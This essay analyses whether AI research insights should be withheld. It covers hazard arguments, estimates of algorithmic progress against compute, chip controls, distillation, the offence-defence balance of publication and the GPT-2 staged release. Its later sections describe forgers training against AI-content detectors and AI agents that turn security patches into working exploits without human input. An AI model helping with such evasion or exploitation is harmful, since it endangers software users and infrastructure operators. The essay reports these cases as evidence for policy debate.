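Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as they arose, and will have AI to help them. He accepts that this will work in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up if capabilities jump. Experts can fail to see such a jump coming. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

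Very advanced AI systems might cause extreme harm, and that possibility is serious enough to count in the argument. But the insights that contribute to these systems don't all carry the same risk. A method that makes training 5% cheaper brings such systems only slightly closer.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI already contributes to its own inputs. Nielsen mentions AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that helped design several generations of the chips that Google runs its AI on. In hours, it produces layouts that would take engineers weeks or months.

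How much such feedback matters depends on its strength. Let A stand for the quality of AI algorithms, c for a constant, and b for how strongly better AI speeds up research. A simple model of progress is then:

dA/dt = c × A^b

If b is 0, there is no feedback and A grows by the same amount each year. If b is 1, A grows exponentially. If b is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and an insight that arrives a little early can bring later ones forward by much more.

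The number of researchers and the supply of chips grew quickly between 2012 and 2023, and could have produced the roughly threefold annual gain in those years without any feedback, so the gain does not show that b is 1.

Even strong feedback could count for or against secrecy. Publishing an insight lets the whole field benefit from the feedback, while keeping it secret limits that benefit to the lab that found it, which may then pull further ahead of everyone who might check its work.

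### Mathematics and physics are general too

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that mathematics and physics are at least as general as AI research. Their results also let people build many things, can be written in a few lines, are hard to withdraw once known, and serve both good and bad purposes. Yet hardly anyone thinks number theory needs special secrecy. Comparing AI insights with four other kinds of knowledge shows where they are similar and where they differ.

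| Knowledge | Range of uses | What someone still needs to do harm | Can one withhold the dangerous part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence of a lethal virus | Narrow: study that virus, design vaccines, or make it | Laboratory equipment and skill | Yes, until someone publishes it |
| Design of a nuclear bomb | One kind of weapon | Fissile material and engineering | To a large extent |
| Theory of nuclear fission | Power, medical isotopes, weapons | A bomb design and fissile material | Not the theory, but the designs and materials |
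| Number theory | Very wide, including the encryption that protects both banks and criminals | Some other technology to apply it to | Hardly at all |
| General AI insight | Very wide | Compute, data and engineers, then a harmful use for the model | Sometimes for a detailed recipe, seldom for a simple idea |

AI insights have nearly as wide a range of uses as number theory, but they can be applied sooner. A developer may be able to use a better training method in its next model within months. A pathogen's genetic sequence or a bomb design is more closely tied to a particular harm, so it is easier to identify and to withhold without losing much else.

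A supporter of secrecy can answer that AI differs in kind from earlier science in one respect. Skilled people have to apply a theorem or a physical theory, but an AI system can apply knowledge itself. A capable enough model might let a weapons project do without biologists entirely, whereas fission theory never reduced the number of physicists a bomb project needed.

This is the best reason to treat AI separately, but it is still a difference of degree. Software has been replacing skilled work for decades, and textbooks and computers have long let less expert people do what once took an expert. Nielsen's own reasoning also suggests this, since he thinks raising human intelligence with genetic engineering or brain implants would carry much the same danger. In his view, the danger comes from greater intellectual capability, whatever it runs on.

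A difference of degree can still justify different treatment. Fireworks and dynamite are both explosives, but it makes sense to regulate dynamite more strictly. If AI entirely replaces experts in fields such as weapons design, the insights behind it could be more dangerous than any earlier general knowledge. The case for special treatment then depends on how capable the resulting systems are, since generality alone isn't enough to justify it.

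### From hazard to secrecy

Suppose that all six premises are true. Special secrecy might still be useless or harmful. Let P₀ be the chance of a catastrophe if a lab relies on ordinary secrecy, P₁ the chance if it adds special measures, and H the size of the harm. Let B be the benefits that the world loses through the extra secrecy, and C its other costs. Special measures are worthwhile only if:

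(P₀ − P₁) × H > B + C

The premises support a large H and perhaps a substantial P₀, but they don't establish P₁, B or C. If others would soon have made the same discovery, P₁ is close to P₀ and the left side is close to zero, however large H is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights labs should protect, but they likewise say the decision depends on the chance of independent discovery, the competitive landscape and the pace of AI development, as well as on the harm an insight could enable.

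Special measures may themselves raise the risk, for instance by keeping outside researchers from noticing a dangerous flaw. If they do, P₁ is higher than P₀, and a larger H weakens the case for secrecy. Some people may argue that if H includes human extinction, it is so large that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs every drawback of special measures, but this argument works only if the measures can't raise the risk.

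Bostrom uses a thought experiment to give a pessimistic account of whether dangerous knowledge can be kept secret. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Few of Szilard's colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government then closed the physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. Staff would leak the secret, spies would steal it, and scientists abroad would make the discovery for themselves.

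Bostrom concludes that censorship "seems to be at best a stopgap measure", so anyone who cites his vulnerable world hypothesis in favour of secrecy is relying on a measure he thinks is weak. His general remedies are far more intrusive policing and much stronger global governance. He says almost nothing about their dangers, which he considers well known.

Secrecy can still be valuable even if it only delays a dangerous AI capability. Bostrom argues that protective technologies should arrive before the dangers they protect against. A two-year delay could be well worth having if somebody used the time to build a defence, but would be worth much less otherwise.

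Partial secrecy may achieve less than expected. Nobody knows how many willing and able attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so Bostrom suggests spreading the probability evenly over several orders of magnitude. On that assumption, he estimates that halving the number of people with destructive motives would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Dividing log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) by the number of orders of magnitude reproduces his figures, giving 5% for six orders and 10% for three.

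Secrecy reduces the number of people able to misuse a method, not the number willing to, but the arithmetic is the same. From the top of a range spanning six orders of magnitude, keeping a method from half of its potential abusers would cut the risk by about 5%. Halving the risk would require keeping the method from 999 in every 1,000. This applies to weapons that individuals can use, not to a lab losing control of its own model.

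A supporter of special secrecy must also show that narrower measures would not work as well. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. This arrangement would obstruct Nielsen's cultist without hiding anything about how AI works.

Stopping a line of research is another alternative to secrecy. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise. According to Nielsen, many of these scientists published an account of the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They relied on publicity to discourage the research.

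## How much an AI idea is worth without computing power

Delaying the spread of an idea is useful only if it delays people who could otherwise have used the idea. Many could not, because a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. If so, governments could perhaps control the chips and let AI ideas circulate, much as they guard uranium but let students learn about fission.

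The objection holds for only some actors. Estimates of how much compute a better algorithm replaces give a rough idea of which ones.

### Ideas measured in units of compute

Effective compute puts ideas and chips into the same unit:

E = T × A

T is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a fixed starting point. A developer who finds a way to get the same result with half the operations has doubled A, which helps as much as buying twice as many chips.

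Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers usually estimate it the way economists estimate productivity. They take the total improvement and subtract the part that extra compute explains.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They fitted formulas that separated the effect of larger models from the effect of better methods. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold improvement a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

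Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate with a different method. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so they combined 38 of them into one scale and gave each of 179 models a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(T) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation shared a recipe and differed in how much compute went into them. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

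That figure is much less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. It could be anywhere from no progress to a fiftyfold gain each year. The two studies also measured different things. One measured how well models predict text, which reflects only the first stage of training, while the other used a broad set of tests, which can pick up later improvements such as better reasoning.

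### A developer with a tenth of the compute

Suppose that a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute. If algorithms improve by a factor r each year, the progress needed to make up a shortage of g times is

years = ln(g) / ln(r)

For a tenfold shortage, the answer is about 2.1 years of progress at threefold a year and about 1.3 years at sixfold.

Stealing the leader's current methods would not be enough for the smaller developer to match the leader's model. It would need methods 2.1 years better than the ones the leader used. If it copied everything the leader knew, it would have equally good algorithms but still only a tenth of the effective compute.

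Such a thief would still be only about ten months behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so a tenfold gap takes about that long to close. If the smaller developer's methods had been two years out of date before the theft, its effective compute would have been lower by a further factor of nine and it would have trailed by about 20 months, so the leak would have halved its delay.

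A rival lab cares about how far it is from the leader, but somebody worried about a dangerous capability cares more about the absolute level of capability. Better ideas reduce the computing power needed to reach that level for everyone who has them. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about two years, which many more organisations can afford.

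*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. The model normally assumes that better algorithms reach everybody. If frontier companies keep their improvements to themselves, catching up could slow substantially. But as long as some progress is still shared across the field, small developers catch up in the long run.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

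All of this arithmetic assumes that an algorithm gives a small developer the same percentage saving as a large one. Ho and colleagues made this assumption explicitly in their 2025 study because they lacked the data to test it, but there is now good reason to doubt it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold total gain estimated by the 2024 study. They first replaced components of a small transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. Combined with the move to the transformer itself, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, well short of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains. Even when the researchers added other papers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the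 total gain stayed below 100-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the step-by-step networks that came before them, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale: it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, the transformer's advantage was 352 times and the total gain from all innovations was about 3,360 times.

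The other change that depended on scale corrected the balance between making a model larger and giving it more text, for a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that anyone who keeps comparing new models with an old baseline will see steady improvement and may attribute it to new ideas, when it comes from one old idea that helps more as compute grows.

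*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the same point:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only if the developer has the compute to use them. Suppose the leader has A = 100 and T = 100, and a follower has A = 10 and T = 10. The follower's capability is 100. If it steals the leader's algorithms, its A rises to 100, but the smaller of A and T is still 10, so its capability remains 100. Under the ordinary assumption that capability is A × T, the theft would have raised the follower's capability tenfold.

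The truth probably lies between these two formulas. The different estimates give very different answers for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Progress needed to make up a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× (1.8× to 5.3×) | 2.1 years (1.4 to 3.9) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6× (1× to 50×) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
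| Gundlach and colleagues, at the compute of 2023 | About 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ operations | About 1.3× | About 8 years |

The last row describes a tiny experiment. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the algorithmic gain at that scale was perhaps 20-fold over the whole decade, less than the gain from better hardware. A hobbyist who reads a leaked paper on training large models may therefore get almost nothing from it.

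A serious competitor is in a different position because it has far more computing power. If the leader trains with 10²⁶ operations, a competitor with a tenth of that has 10²⁵, hundreds of times the 2023 level in the table. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a technique cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows smoothly in between, a developer with a tenth of the larger budget still gets a factor of about 3.1, losing less than a quarter of the benefit.

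Davidson also argues that scale-dependence hardly distorts comparisons between one year's methods and the next, because compute doesn't grow much in a year. In another hypothetical example, holding compute fixed lowers the measured annual gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. A correction of that size would leave a recently leaked idea with most of its value.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence has limits too. Their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results over several orders of magnitude. The old networks might have done better with more careful tuning. The study also stops at 2023 and covers neither reinforcement learning nor reasoning models.

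*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation for the finding: developers may have discovered methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If this is right, a shortage of chips would push researchers towards methods that work without them.

### Finding an idea also takes compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

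The two statements are compatible, because labs use compute to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Researchers have many ideas, most of which fail, and experiments show which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

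A lab with the same researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed, taking nearly three years to discover what the leader discovers in one. The exponents are rough, but the model shows why a developer short of chips may gain a great deal from a leak, because it gets the answer without having to run the experiments.

An innovation that helps only in large training runs can look unimpressive in small ones, so a middle-sized developer with little compute may test it and discard it. If the same developer learned that it works at 10²⁵ operations, it might risk its whole budget on one run.

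### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the usual example of ideas making up for a shortage of chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, with about a tenth of the compute and budget. The researchers credit algorithmic innovations for at least part of this. On those tests, DeepSeek seems to have largely overcome the same tenfold shortage as in the worked example.

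The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on compute for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A group that knew DeepSeek's methods but had only $5.6 million would have had to get the training run right on the first try.

DeepSeek's better training methods did not remove its shortage of computing power, since it also needs chips after training to run its models for users. In November 2026, people in China reported that the company had begun to save computing power by capping daily use and cutting off long conversations for non-paying users (Lim 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

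The case of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is stronger evidence that chips matter. The US government says the company bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of this overseas computing. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely.

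This is a forecast from people who may have an interest in the rule, so it deserves some caution. But Moonshot already knows how to build models close to the frontier, so a shortage of ideas can't explain the delay it expects. If the forecast is right, chip controls would slow a capable company by perhaps half but would not stop it.

Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, illustrates both the need for computing power and the value of ideas. According to The Business Times' sources, the new restrictions could delay its large GLM-5.5 model into 2027. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets this model match others three or four times its size.

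Z.AI was also delayed because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation. A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its maker trained it, so hiding the training method doesn't prevent distillation. Distillation also saves some of the compute that chip controls try to deny.

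### Improving a model that somebody else trained

The objection that an AI idea is worth little without computing power is weakest for low-compute methods that strengthen an open-weight model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it on a small set of examples or giving it tools. The model's developer has already done most of the computation, so a small group could gain more from a leaked idea of this kind than from a far more important discovery about how to train large models.

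Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute for the first stage of training. By that estimate, one family of ideas could make up for the entire shortage in the worked example. Reasoning models need more compute to run, though, because they produce much more text before they answer, so part of the demand for compute moves from training to use.

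Some of the training after the main run also takes a lot of computing power. A small group could not repeat the reinforcement learning behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on a few rented chips. Once the weights were public, though, it could download them, and no restriction on training compute would prevent this.

### Whom a leak helps, and how far chip controls can replace secrecy

A leaked idea about training large models helps other frontier labs most, since they can use it at once. Anthropic's behaviour fits this. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

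Other organisations may also have enough chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies or runs services such as recommender systems. Some of the owners of this compute could train a large model if they had the methods and the staff. A state could also direct its companies to pool their chips.

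A well-funded developer under chip restrictions gains less from each idea than the leader does, but may gain more relative to what it could have found alone. A small group that cannot train a large model has almost no use for the same idea unless it can sell it. Such a group can directly use only methods that improve existing models with little computing power, and whether it could then turn a better model into a weapon is a separate question.

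Controlling chips can therefore replace some secrecy about training large models. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them more easily than it can track conversations. But the controls also leak. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on compute less effective. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw Anthropic's figures as a problem for proposals to publish algorithms and monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If some frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had made its claim only about most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more.

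Even so, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same capability. At threefold progress a year, it would have to cut the threshold to a tenth of its current level after about 2.1 years. If secrecy slowed progress outside the leading labs to twofold a year, the government could wait about 3.3 years before making that cut.

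## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Some people would misuse a published AI idea, and others would use it to stop misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines which group gains more. They borrowed the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations scholars, who had applied it to weapons such as the machine gun. Knowledge favours offence if it helps people cause harm more than it helps others prevent it.

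They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

### What attackers gain

Publication matters less if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by getting it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*.

Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without large investments in equipment and expertise. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too, as when a forger studies a detector to evade it.

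More capable attackers are better able to use a paper, but they are also more likely to have found the result without it. Publication therefore helps moderately capable attackers most, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". In a hypothetical example, a hobbyist has a 5% chance of being able to apply a method and no chance of discovering it, so publication raises the hobbyist's chance of using it by 5 percentage points. A criminal group with a 70% chance of being able to apply it and a 10% chance of discovering it gains 63 points (0.7 × 0.9). A state laboratory that could certainly apply it, but had a 90% chance of discovering it anyway, gains only 10 points.

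Each part of a publication helps a different group. A deep insight helps skilled teams that fell just short of finding it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford the training run.

### What defenders gain

How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. A warning is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about the one disclosed, but redundant if there is only one way to misuse a technology and everyone can see it.

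Three more factors apply only to defenders. Publication has to attract people and money to the search for a solution. An effective solution has to exist, which it may not if the weakness is fundamental or the attack overwhelms any defence. The solution also has to reach the people at risk without too much expense or disruption. A website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once, but a fix that millions of people must each adopt will spread slowly.

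### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten teams are about to find the same dangerous result. Each can truthfully say that staying silent would achieve nothing, because the other nine will publish. If all ten reason this way, the result gets published, even if every team would have preferred that the whole field keep it quiet. Shevlane and Dafoe's question avoids this problem.

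Secrecy works less well when other teams don't keep it. If one of ten teams with the same finding withholds it, and each of the other nine has an independent 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 0.2%. A team that withholds its paper in those circumstances gives up the paper's benefits and gains at most a delay.

The rule also seems somewhat inconsistent. Shevlane and Dafoe do count the possibility that attackers will make the discovery themselves, presumably because attackers don't take part in the field's decisions. But a laboratory that will publish regardless of what its peers decide doesn't take part in those decisions either. It seems better to disregard publication by other teams only if a shared norm could influence them.

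### Software flaws, viruses and master keys

Computer security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often favours defence. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it with little effort. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

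These conditions often fail elsewhere. Publishing how to make a virus helps defenders much less if nobody can develop a vaccine, and HIV still has none after decades of work. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and Shevlane and Dafoe see the dispute as a clash between two professions whose habits suited different kinds of flaw.

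AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Telling the public to distrust what it reads has a similar drawback, because people may also stop believing true information.

Detectors are the usual defense against AI-made content, but attackers can train against them. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, in order to study such news. They found that articles which had already passed through Grover's detector were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of these new articles. To use even a good detector of fake voices, a telephone company might have to monitor ordinary calls.

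Publication may help defenders less than it first appears to. Large technology companies often have to provide the defence, and publication may add little to what they know. They employ many AI researchers, so they are the defenders most likely to have made the discovery themselves.

### GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a year of argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs, which was new. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a model about 8% as large, but withheld the full model, its training code and its data.

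OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. The experiment tested withholding a model more than withholding an idea, because OpenAI publicly announced that it had trained a transformer more than ten times larger than its predecessor on more than ten times as much data. OpenAI also noted that the techniques were so central to AI that nobody could control this research without slowing the whole field.

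In May the company adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions over time and sharing the largest with selected partners. It released a version about a quarter of the full model's size that month, one about half its size in August, and the full model in November.

The delay produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

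With the final release, OpenAI published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and admitted that releasing it would also help people evade detection. The company thought 95% was too low for a detector used alone, and had earlier estimated that a practical system might need 99.9% or more. A platform that checks a million genuine messages will make 50,000 false accusations if its detector wrongly flags 5% of them, and 1,000 if it wrongly flags 0.1%.

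Two attempts to copy GPT-2 show how capable a replicator had to be. Connor Leahy, a student, trained a model of the same size on computers that Google lent him for free, and announced that he would release it on 1 July. The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* recounts what followed. Leahy published about 11,000 words defending his plan and asked for objections. He held to the plan after an hour's talk with OpenAI staff, but changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He still believed most of his arguments about GPT-2, but decided that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

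Leahy gave up little by not releasing his copy of GPT-2. He reported in an *Addendum* that it was much worse than the original. On one test of predicting text, where lower is better, it scored 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper as closely as he could, but differences in the training set-up caused the poor result. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought his decision was purely symbolic, and suspected that respectful attention from prominent people had made it easier.

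In August, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. The students had no earlier experience with language models, and argued that if they could do it, many others could too. But they had adapted Grover's published code and reused most of its settings. Their success is evidence that GPT-2 was easy to copy once another team had published a similar system, but it doesn't show that the GPT-2 paper alone was enough.

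Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan released their replication of GPT-2. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI by arguing that these models weren't dangerous. When his team published its own model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

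Other researchers took positions in between. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because the work was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover and also staged its release, approved of the intention but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

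OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the original can't fully explain this, since the Brown copy had been available since August, but three months is a short time for misuse to appear.

Five years later, Clark judged in *Import AI 375* that all the predicted misuses had happened, though mostly much later than expected and with far better models. OpenAI had imagined opponents as skilled as itself, but misuse spread when simple interfaces let anyone use the technology. This suggests that easy tools can add more attackers than papers do. Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked people into copying it. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, but the Brown students said they started because OpenAI refused to release the model.

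Clark's other argument against withholding is that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen, by his rough estimate, from about $50,000 to $250. A drop that large makes permanent control hopeless, though a nine-month delay may still be useful.

Staged release can also fail quickly. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

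### Two papers compared

Shevlane and Dafoe don't put numbers on their factors. One simple way to do so is:

harm added = attackers × (1 − chance they would have had it anyway) × chance they can use it × extra harm from each

harm prevented = existing harm × (1 − chance defenders would have had it anyway) × chance they can use it × share of harm a solution stops × share of targets that adopt it

Consider a paper that makes training any model cheaper and a paper that describes a detector of AI-made media. Every figure below is invented.

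| Invented figure | Training improvement | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Potential attackers | 100 groups | 100 groups |
| Attackers would have had it anyway | 40% | 50% |
| Attackers can use it | 10% | 20% |
| Extra harm from each | $10 million | $2 million |
| **Harm added** | **$60 million** | **$20 million** |
| Existing harm | $500 million | $500 million |
| Defenders would have had it anyway | 80% | 30% |
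| Defenders can use it | 90% | 80% |
| Share of harm a solution stops | 20% | 40% |
| Share of targets that adopt it | 50% | 50% |
| **Harm prevented** | **$9 million** | **$56 million** |

Publishing the training improvement adds a net $51 million of harm, while publishing the detector prevents a net $36 million. The detector's benefit depends heavily on how many targets adopt it. If only 10% did, it would prevent about $11 million of harm, less than the $20 million that publication adds by showing forgers what to avoid. Publication breaks even at about 18% adoption.

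Inventors can also share their work with only some people. The detector's inventors could give it only to the platforms that would run it, which would keep much of the benefit and deny most forgers a copy to test their forgeries against. Limited sharing would be harder for the training improvement, because so many developers would benefit from it.

### What the framework leaves out

The calculation for the training improvement leaves out its benefits to developers. If it saved them $500 million, publishing it would be worthwhile despite the extra misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude economic growth, scientific progress and the other ordinary benefits of research from their framework, which they present as one input to a decision. Such benefits can be hard to foresee. The Brown students had to assemble their own training text to copy GPT-2, and in 2023 people were still downloading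 that dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Looking only at average harm can also obscure rare catastrophes. In the example, publication gives the training improvement to six groups that would otherwise not have used it. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, that risk alone would add $600 million of expected harm and reverse the decision again. Nobody knows such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so for the most general insights the framework is mainly useful for identifying what people disagree about.

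Shevlane and Dafoe's main analysis covers only deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to accidents by replacing attackers with careless users. The best defence may then be to repair the technology before publishing it. This works for a text generator that produces obscenities, but it helps less with a powerful system that nobody yet knows how to make safe. They also leave out structural risks, such as unemployment or military instability, which can arise even if no individual user does anything wrong.

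Deciding what to assess is also difficult. GPT-2's users could hardly steer what it wrote, so some people thought it harmless, but later models began to remove that limitation by accepting instructions such as a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to. This is sensible, but it makes the answer more speculative, and for a general training method the family could include most of AI.

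Researchers' habits are also an obstacle. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that draws on 42 interviews, Shevlane observes that AI scientists build the things they study. When they share a model to let others check their results, they also give them a working system. He found that attempts to change this practice met resistance and made slow progress.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

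Recent attacks weaken the example that Shevlane and Dafoe thought most favourable to disclosure. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google found an AI framework that analyses security patches and writes attacks on the flaws they repair. A patch has always given attackers a clue to the flaw, but working out an attack took skill and time. Markovic (2026) describes in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* one framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input. Users now have less time to install a patch before an attack arrives.

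Some of these attacks do serious damage. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and officials may be more likely to hear about attacks that worked.

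AI agents probably also widen the Goldilocks zone at its lower end. If an agent can turn a paper into working code, people who could not have applied the research themselves now can. At the upper end, agents may help capable attackers discover results without the paper, which would make publication matter less to them. Which effect is larger will depend on the research. The reported attacks don't show which is larger, because they involved people using finished models. They are better evidence for controlling access to models that can hack than for keeping training methods secret. The two measures are connected, though, since Moonshot's experience with Kimi suggests that a model gets much of its hacking skill from general training.

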